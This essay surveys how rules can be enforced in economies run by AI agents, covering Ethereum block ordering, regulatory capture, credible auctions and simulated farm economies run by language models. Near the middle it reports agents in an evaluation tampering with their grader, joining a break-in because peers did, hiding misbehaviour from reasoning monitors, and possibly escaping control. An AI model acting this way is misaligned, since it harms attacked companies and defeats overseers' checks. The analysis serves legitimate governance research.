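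In 2021, the research group Flashbots introduced private channels through which traders could send their preferred transaction orderings straight to the producers, then known as miners. Within five months, mining groups with over 97% of Ethereum's computing power had adopted its software. The participants had reorganised the market without breaking Ethereum's rules. Miners' earnings rose and traders' fell. Mancino and Sevim cite a study covering May 2020 to March 2022, in which 48% of sandwich attacks went through Flashbots and two mining groups produced 90% of Flashbots blocks.

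A redesign in September 2022 had specialist "builders" assemble blocks and bid to have them included, so that small participants could share the profits without expert knowledge of ordering. The profit sharing largely worked, since those who accepted the bids kept about 90% of the profits. But power moved to the builders. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, two of them together had 87.7%, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

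Zhang and colleagues studied two years of transactions and found that 75 streams of orders, each going mainly to favoured builders, supplied about 71% of builders' trading revenue. Builders needed these orders to win blocks, but traders sent them to builders who were already winning. The leading builders later kept their market share even when this income fluctuated. Zhang and colleagues blame the redesign itself, because it rewards size, leaves some builders better informed than others and makes it hard for new builders to enter.

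Traders also operate across blockchains, so no single blockchain's rules govern everything they do. Between September 2023 and August 2024, they made 242,535 trades that exploited price differences between blockchains, and five accounts made more than half of them.

People and firms did all this with bots much simpler than today's AI agents. Not all of it was harmful, since some trades that depend on ordering keep prices consistent between markets or keep lenders solvent. But the episode undermines the idea that rules are safe once they are public and automatic. Researchers suggested remedies early on, including batch auctions like those that Inverso and colleagues recommend, but few applications adopted them, and the participants who controlled the ordering were making money from it.

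### Moving out of reach

Political borders would also limit the rules for agent economies. Stigler observed that regulating only part of a market seldom works. If junior executives in one state organised to raise their pay, employers would recruit elsewhere. He found that professions with a national market generally lacked full state licensing. Software is easier to move than people, so if a country fined collusion between pricing agents, companies might run the agents abroad and charge its citizens the same high prices.

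A regulator can respond by controlling an agent's access to customers rather than where it runs. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that developers may have to build agents that deal only through approved platforms, which could monitor them. An owner who moved such an agent abroad would lose its customers. This works best in a market too large for companies to give up. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues that common standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to deter such moves, even without worldwide agreement.

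### When the public loses its leverage

Capture theory treats the public as badly organised but potentially powerful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take away much of that power. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but also because these systems depend on them. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A state that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

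If AI systems did most of this work, the state would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to the public. A government that drew most of its taxes from AI companies might worry more about losing the companies than about losing votes. With no motive beyond its own profit, each company could spend its earnings on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and use the resulting rules to replace still more people.

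Stigler thought an industry had to offer political parties votes and resources. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens would keep their votes but lose the ability to strike and the wages that pay for campaigns. In the earlier example, weakening the rule might still cost 1,000, but those who wanted it weaker would have grown richer and its defenders poorer.

Some obvious remedies could make matters worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people no longer need jobs to live, but they depend on a government that doesn't need them. If the law limits what AI systems may own, companies gain more by evading the limits as the forbidden activity becomes more valuable. Countries that accept such limits may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to serve mostly as "stopgaps".

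Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and offer no measurements showing that the process is under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who were losing their jobs might slow that progress while they still could. The rentier comparison isn't decisive either, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian case also suggests that it matters whether strong institutions exist before the money arrives. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people will find it easier to protect their influence now than after the economy no longer depends on their work.

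### Making rules harder to change

Designers can protect a rule by publishing it in full and leaving officials no discretion. A lobbyist has little to gain from an official who can impose only the penalties on a published list. But publishing the rule also lets agents see which measure to exploit, as with the governance graph. Ethereum also shows that the designer has to find every valuable choice the rules leave open. A fixed method of ordering transactions, or a single price for each batch, would have given block producers much less to sell.

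Participants can still campaign to replace a published rule, so the procedure for amending it matters too. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) calls a voting rule self-stable if a society using it would not vote to replace it. Suppose ten trading platforms jointly govern an agent economy, and every decision takes seven votes. Seven platforms want frequent changes, so they would prefer a threshold of six, and they have just enough votes to adopt it. They would fail if changing the threshold took eight votes.

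Barberà and Jackson prove that some societies have no self-stable rule when the same threshold applies to ordinary decisions and to changes in the threshold itself. If the two thresholds can differ, a self-stable combination always exists, but the threshold for changing the rule has to be high enough. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, yet a ballot proposition could change that requirement by a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a bond under either requirement.

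The theory takes the list of voters as given. In an agent economy, votes would have to belong to verified people or organisations, for the same reason that token budgets would.

Rival monitors make it more expensive to weaken detection. If the inspectors in the earlier example get an independent competitor that also catches a quarter of violations, the two together catch about 44%. An agent that spends 2 to weaken one of them still faces a 32.5% chance of detection and an average penalty of 16.25. Weakening both costs 4 and leaves an average penalty of 9.5, so the agent would lose 3.5 by violating the rule. Even if 1,000 agents shared the cost of weakening both monitors and paid 2 each, each agent would lose 1.5. This protection disappears if both monitors run on the same model and miss the same violations.

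Laffont and Tirole propose countering capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. In the original example, if a violation gained an agent only 5 instead of 10, it would no longer be worthwhile, whether agents hid their own violations or shared the cost of weakening detection. But to reduce the stakes in Laffont and Tirole's theory, the regulator has to make a firm's profits depend less on its performance, which gives the firm less reason to cut its costs. A government could instead limit how much participants may spend on influence. The limit should apply to each owner, because an owner could get around a limit on each agent by running more agents.

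All these protections can also preserve a bad rule. Barberà and Jackson ask which constitutions last, and say explicitly that they are not ranking them. In *How to Amend a Constitution?*, Abramowitz and colleagues (2020) warn that a constitution has little force if it is too easy to change, but can become unstable if it is too hard to change, because it frustrates the people who live under it.

Suppose a new kind of agent can gain 20 from a violation that used to be worth 10. The average penalty of 12.5 no longer deters it, so the sanction has to rise above 80 to do so. If raising the sanction takes eight votes out of ten, three platforms that profit from the violations can block the increase, using the same high threshold that used to stop opponents from weakening the rule.

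One compromise is to make the procedure for setting sanctions hard to change but let the size of the sanctions vary. The rulebook could tie the sanction to a published estimate of what violations are worth, so that the sanction rises without a vote when the estimate rises. But agents and their owners would then have a reason to influence the estimate.

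## Must the enforcer stand outside the system?

Whoever publishes that estimate has interests too, as do the inspectors who rely on it and the officials who appoint them. Mechanism design usually doesn't model such people as players. In an auction, for example, it gives the bidders incentives and assumes that the auctioneer will follow the announced rules. The objection is that a real society has no enforcer outside it. Its enforcers can gain by bending its rules, so someone has to design incentives for them, and then for whoever supervises them.

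### Guarding the guardians

Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over a wife because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards could watch the first, but a third set would have to watch the second, and so on. Since no society has infinitely many guards, enforcement looks impossible.

Hurwicz thought this too gloomy, because people do follow many rules most of the time. He described several ways in which the chain of guards can end. Some penalties need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of a car leaving by the wrong exit. A few honest people, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", have enough power or standing to stop others from being corrupt. Elections can help even without intervenors. The police and the elected officials who supervise them may all be corrupt, but voters can remove the officials, which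 gives the officials a reason to keep the police honest.

Ambition can have the same effect. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted them. These officials were unelected, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

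Guards can also watch one another in a circle, which removes the need for infinitely many guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if watching keeps people honest. But each guard still needs a reason to report the others. If the treasure is worth 90 and the three guards agree to split it equally, a guard would report the others only if reporting brought more than 30.

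None of this is guaranteed to work. Hurwicz mentions Prohibition, which American authorities never enforced effectively. He also points out that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

### The auctioneer who invents a bid

Even a small institution can have an untrustworthy guardian. In the painting auction, Carol bid 100 and Dan bid 60, so Carol should pay 60. If only the auctioneer sees the bids, the auctioneer can tell Carol that someone else bid 99 and charge her 99. Carol can't detect the lie, because a real rival might have bid 99.

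In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call such cheating "safe", meaning that whatever each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer never does better by cheating safely than by following the rules. In practice, an auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was well above the next highest bid. Some sellers of online advertising have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

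Akbarpour and Li compare three common types of auction:

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Truthful bidding always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | yes | no | yes |
| Winner pays second-highest bid | yes | yes | no |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | no | yes | yes |

If Carol pays her own bid, the auctioneer can't raise her price by lying about Dan's. But she then has to guess how low she can bid and still win.

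The rising-price auction is credible for a less obvious reason. The auctioneer could pretend that Dan was still bidding after he had quit at 60, but doesn't yet know how high Carol will go. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anything up to 110. Stopping at 60 brings in 60 for certain. Carrying on to 80 has only a 60% chance of keeping Carol in, so it brings in 48 on average. The auctioneer therefore does better by being honest, but only if the bidding starts high enough, at 55 in this example. At lower prices, the auctioneer would make more on average by inventing bids.

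Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction can have all three properties if it also earns the seller as much as possible and charges only the winner. They assume that the bidders' values are independent and that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. The problem would disappear if everyone announced their bids publicly at the same moment, but many bidders want privacy. There also isn't always time for a rising price, since some online advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds. An agent marketplace that ran at that speed would have to give up either credibility or truthful bidding.

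### What it costs to keep a ruler honest

A government can take far more than a dishonest auctioneer, who can steal only the gap between two bids. *Political Economy of Mechanisms* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2008) studies an economy in which a self-interested politician runs the mechanism. Each year, citizens decide how much to work, the politician divides what they have produced, and citizens vote on whether to keep the politician. Only the prospect of losing office and earning nothing afterwards stops the politician from seizing the whole year's output.

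Suppose output is 100 a year and the politician values next year's income at 90% of this year's. An income of 10 every year is then worth 100 in total, just enough that the politician gains nothing by seizing everything. At 80%, the income would have to be 20 a year.

Citizens therefore have to pay the politician to govern honestly, and they have to pay more when output is higher, because there is more to steal. At first, this makes it worthwhile for them to work a little less than they otherwise would, since they lose almost nothing by giving up the least valuable output and they owe the politician less. The effect on the economy resembles that of a tax on work.

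Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under the best arrangement for citizens, this distortion eventually disappears if the politician is at least as patient as they are. Citizens can promise the politician larger rewards later, and a reward in year ten discourages theft in all the years before it. If the politician is less patient than the citizens, the distortion lasts forever. The politician keeps collecting the payments in both cases. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski extend these results in a companion paper, under some further assumptions, to a well-meaning government that can't commit to future taxes.

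So a society can discipline its enforcer from within, but only if it pays the politician and citizens can remove one who steals. A politician who could seize everything and stay in office would have no reason to accept 10 a year.

### Why AI makes enforcement harder

In a market as fast as the sandbox economy, AI systems would do most of the enforcing. Voters and officials at the top of the chain of enforcement would then depend on whatever those systems reported.

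Agents may also attack the software that judges them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

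*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes the agents' reasoning from reports on the incident. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then added "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack unethical and refused. The first agent illustrates Hurwicz's point that people may stop obeying a rule when everyone around them is breaking it. The second behaved as an honest guard would, but its refusal didn't stop the others.

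A designer might use one AI system to monitor another and reward the monitor for honest reports, as Bergemann and colleagues propose. But someone would still have to make sure the designer gives the promised rewards.

A country needs other governments' help to act against owners abroad, which adds another layer of enforcers. No world government can make them help, so each will do so only if it has its own reasons.

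A government may come to depend on the agents it is supposed to police. Suppose a network of agents breaks a rule and does harm worth 30, but shutting it down would cost the state 50 in lost taxes and services. Once the violation has happened, the government is better off doing nothing. The network's owners can work this out in advance, so the threat won't deter them. A smaller penalty that the government was willing to impose would work better. A state might be even more hesitant to suspend agents that its armed forces relied on. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) lists importance to national security among the features that could make AI's impact different from that of earlier automation.

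Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens could lose some of their own power at the same time. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people stop working if the politician leaves them worse off than they would be without a job. This limits what the politician can do to them even between elections, but only while the economy needs their work.

### Rules that keep themselves

The main reply is that no society has ever had an outside enforcer. Judges, police officers and soldiers belong to the societies they protect, and nobody above them makes them do their jobs. Most rules that last are self-enforcing, meaning people keep them because of how others would respond to a violation.

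Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. Two generals each have to decide whether to keep obeying him. Each cell lists General A's payoff first.

| | B refuses | B obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A obeys** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

If each general expects the other to refuse to obey the president, both refuse and the president has to go. If each expects the other to obey, both obey and the president stays. Both patterns are Nash equilibria. A constitution helps because each general can learn from it what to expect of the other, even though it is only a piece of paper. Economists use the term "focal point" for an outcome that people settle on because everyone expects it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, builds on Hurwicz's account of institutions as rules that people enforce within a larger game, and suggests a version that leaves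 room for focal points.

Small groups can also enforce agreements without a state. Hurwicz cites work by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, who disagreed with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that enforcement needs a sovereign. They stressed that members of a group can enforce agreements on one another.

This is a good answer to the claim that enforcement is impossible without an outsider, but it doesn't show that AI agents would enforce rules that benefit people. The generals stand to gain from the constitution, while agents that protected people's share of the economy might gain nothing or even lose by it.

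### A farming economy without human control

In Chassang's model of this hard case, AI agents run the economy and people can no longer intervene. People write the agents' original principles, but these can change over time. The agents have to police one another.

Half the farms in the model grow barley and half grow hops. Farms meet in pairs, one of each kind, and can make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die, and new ones go to existing farms in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that acquired it. People provide nothing in return for their beer, so giving it to them slows a farm's growth.

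Suppose 99 farms in 100 give people half their beer and the other one gives nothing. The selfish farm invests twice as much as each of the others. Each time new farms replace the whole population, the ratio of selfish to sharing farms doubles, from 1:99 to 2:99 and so on. After seven full rounds, it is 128:99, and 56% of farms are selfish. No farm has to plan this, and the sharing farms contribute to it by trading with anyone, including selfish farms.

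They could instead refuse to trade with farms that don't share. But while every farm shares, a farm that forgets this rule loses nothing. Forgetful farms can therefore become common, and selfish farms can then trade with them. A further rule against trading with forgetful farms would have the same problem, because no farm would lose anything by dropping it. Chassang proves that any finite list of such rules can collapse this way, starting with the last one.

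This is Juvenal's problem applied to rules instead of guards. Chassang's strict enforcers solve it much as Hurwicz's circle does, with a rule that refers to itself. They trade only with farms that share and that also follow this same rule. A farm that breaks any part of the rule loses its trading partners, so selfishness can't spread from a few farms.

Strict enforcement works only while the enforcers are common, though. Selfish farms can trade only with one another, and so can the enforcers. If enforcers give away half their beer, these are the average amounts that each kind of farm invests, where 1 is what a farm could invest if it always traded and kept everything:

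| Share of farms that are selfish | Strict enforcer invests | Selfish farm invests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Selfish farms die out when they make up less than a third of the population, but above a third they grow faster than enforcers, whose refusals then mostly hurt themselves. If farms' principles keep changing at random, the selfish share will eventually exceed a third. Getting back is harder, because enforcers have to reach two thirds before they grow faster again. Chassang proves that when such changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, the enforcers' long-run share shrinks towards zero as the number of farms grows, and it is already below 1 in 500 with ten farms.

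Chassang's pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap by changing their behaviour as their share of farms changes. When they are a large majority, they share with people and refuse to trade with other kinds of farm. When they are a minority, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer. If they wait until they make up at least two thirds of farms before giving away up to half their beer, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. Chassang proves that if these are the only two kinds of farm and changes are rare, all farms are then pragmatic at least half the time. But people get nothing while pragmatic farms are below the threshold.

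### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, make every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a short written constitution, which its trading partner could read. New farms replaced 40 old ones each round. The model revised every constitution after each round, and each farm had a one-in-four chance of getting a principle the model had rewritten from scratch.

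All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, which told them to give people at least half their beer. The pragmatic version allowed 30% if the trading partner didn't share, and relaxed the trading rules whenever the average share going to people fell below 40%. These are the averages from ten runs of each version:

| | No enforcement | Simple enforcers | Strict enforcers | Pragmatic enforcers |
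|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer given to people | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Units of beer given to people | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Units of beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Trades that succeeded | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Sharing without enforcement collapsed quickly. Strict enforcers kept it going longer than simple ones, but fell more steeply once selfish farms were established. Strict enforcers provided people with hardly any more beer than simple ones did, because about a quarter of the trades failed. Enforcement can therefore protect people's share of the economy while making the economy smaller.

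Pragmatic enforcers gave people the most beer, including when Chassang repeated the experiment with two other models. The order of the other groups was less reliable. In a single-run test with GPT-5 mini, people got less beer from strict enforcers than from simple ones.

Even the pragmatic farms gave away less over time. By rounds 80 to 100, the other three populations were giving people only about 6% of their beer. On most farms, sharing faded gradually because the constitution was the farm's only memory and had room for just ten principles, and notes about which seeds grew best crowded out the promises to people. Many farms still rejected partners late in the runs, when little sharing was left to protect, so a self-enforcing rule can evidently persist after it stops serving its purpose.

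It isn't clear how much of the pragmatic farms' success came from being pragmatic. Their constitution mentioned people's share in more of its principles than the other constitutions did, which may have made the commitment harder to erase. Unlike the other farms, they were also told the average share from the previous round. A comparison group with the same reminders and information but no flexibility would have helped separate these effects.

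### When agents can't read one another's principles

The model's most important assumption is that farms can see one another's true principles before they trade. A selfish farm that could display a strict enforcer's constitution without following it would trade with everyone, keep everything and spread as quickly as it would with no enforcement.

Partial detection can be enough. If enforcers give away half their beer, a rare impostor grows more slowly than the enforcers only if they detect it in more than half of its meetings. If they gave away 10%, detecting it in more than 10% of meetings would be enough. Smaller transfers to people are therefore easier to defend, but they must still be large enough for people to live on.

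It is hard to tell which principles real agents follow. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes details of the constitution for its Claude models, but outsiders would struggle to check that the document guides every decision, especially without the company's private information. Agents might instead judge one another by their past choices, a possibility Chassang leaves for future work.

For the model to work, farms must also depend on one another. A company that grew both barley and hops could make its own beer and ignore a boycott. If a few companies came to control whole chains of production, agents would have little power to discipline them by refusing to trade.

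Keeping people in the market may not be enough to solve the problem. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own profit-seeking firms. The firms' machines make consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine inherits the software of the machine that made it. Small copying errors lead some machines to put slightly more effort into making machines and slightly less into making goods.

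If buyers can see exactly how a machine's software works, they pay less for such machines, and the machines die out. Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, then in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The result depends on very small deviations. Suppose a machine that diverts an extra fraction *x* of its output grows faster by *x*, while the market's penalty, which depends on someone noticing, is 10 times *x* squared. A machine that diverts 0.2 gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, so it dies out. One that diverts 0.05 gains 0.05 and loses only 0.025, so it spreads. Monitoring ten times as precise would stop the second machine too, but not one that diverted 0.005. Once a small deviation has become normal, another can follow, and the total deviation grows.

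This is a warning about relying on prices alone. Ely and Szentes don't include a regulator who could recall the machines and compare them with the original design. That comparison might catch drift that had built up over many generations. *The Selfish Machine* makes a related objection to evolutionary arguments about AI. It argues that even fierce competition needn't favour selfishness, because people choose which systems to copy and can select for obedience, much as they did when they domesticated animals. But it agrees that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, as Chassang assumes they do.

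### People as part of the enforcement

People may be able to keep some control over AI agents without standing above them. Lo and Zhao study an arrangement in which AI systems depend on people for repairs. Copies of one system share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helping people is a kind of insurance against such faults.

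Suppose two families of AI systems start with 100 copies each. The selfish family doubles every year, while the helpful one spends resources on people and grows by half each year. After nine years, there are 51,200 selfish copies and 3,844 helpful ones. A fault then disables 99% of both. People restore the helpful family to half its size before the fault and leave the selfish one alone, so 1,922 helpful copies and 512 selfish ones remain. The helpful family is now larger, even though helping people slowed its growth every year.

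This needs no outside enforcer, but it works only if people know which systems helped them and AI systems cannot repair themselves. Both conditions can fail. A family that could restore its own copies would have less reason to help anyone. Checking how AI systems behave also takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. The guards' incentives are a weak point here too. Lo and Zhao add that natural selection could favour some helpfulness, but not enough for people to survive.

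Harsher punishment isn't a simple substitute. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AI systems imperfectly, a heavy penalty can leave a system better off faking good behaviour or escaping control than behaving well. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

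The enforcer can be part of the system, but it must be able to detect violations, have the power to respond, and gain more by responding than by ignoring them. People meet these conditions best while AI systems still need them. Chassang's results suggest that agents could do some of the enforcement once that need ends, but their protection of people weakened in every simulation.

### What smart contracts and public logs can replace

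Some designers hope that software can replace a trusted enforcer. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. It is a little like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, since no guard has to decide whether to act.

A smart contract could do much of the auctioneer's job. Carol and Dan would each publish a cryptographic fingerprint that fixed their bid without revealing it. After bidding closed, they would reveal their bids, and the program would charge Carol 60. The auctioneer couldn't change the price afterwards, but could still enter sealed bids of 80, 99 and 120 under false names, wait for Carol to reveal her 100, and then reveal only the 80 and the 99. This would be expensive if bidders lost a deposit for each bid they didn't reveal. The auctioneer would then have to guess Carol's value in advance, which is the same gamble that keeps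 the auctioneer honest in the rising-price auction.

A public log helps in a different way, by ruling out the innocent explanations that make cheating safe. If Carol could check every bid and who made it, the auctioneer couldn't get away with inventing a bid of 99. The log in a governance graph could similarly show that the software had let a favoured firm go unpunished. But someone still has to act on this evidence, by voting, suing or taking their business elsewhere.

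A blockchain still relies on people to enforce its rules. Those who run its computers do so because they are paid to, but they will also sell any valuable choice the rules leave them, as Ethereum's traders and block producers showed. Relying on many such people can be safer than relying on one official, because a cheat has to win over more of them.

Programs also can't easily verify facts about the outside world. A smart contract can confiscate a deposit if a batch of medicine is faulty, but it can't test the medicine. It has to rely on a report from a person, a sensor or another AI system, and whoever controls the report has a reason to accept payment for a false one. The contract also can't confiscate anything that the owner hasn't already placed under its control.

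A smart contract can be incomplete, like any other contract. Suppose a contract fines any agent that stops delivering electricity, and an agent stops because a power line has fallen across a road. A contract that nobody can override will fine the agent for doing the right thing. But if an official can cancel fines, the owners of agents that deserve to be fined could bribe the official.
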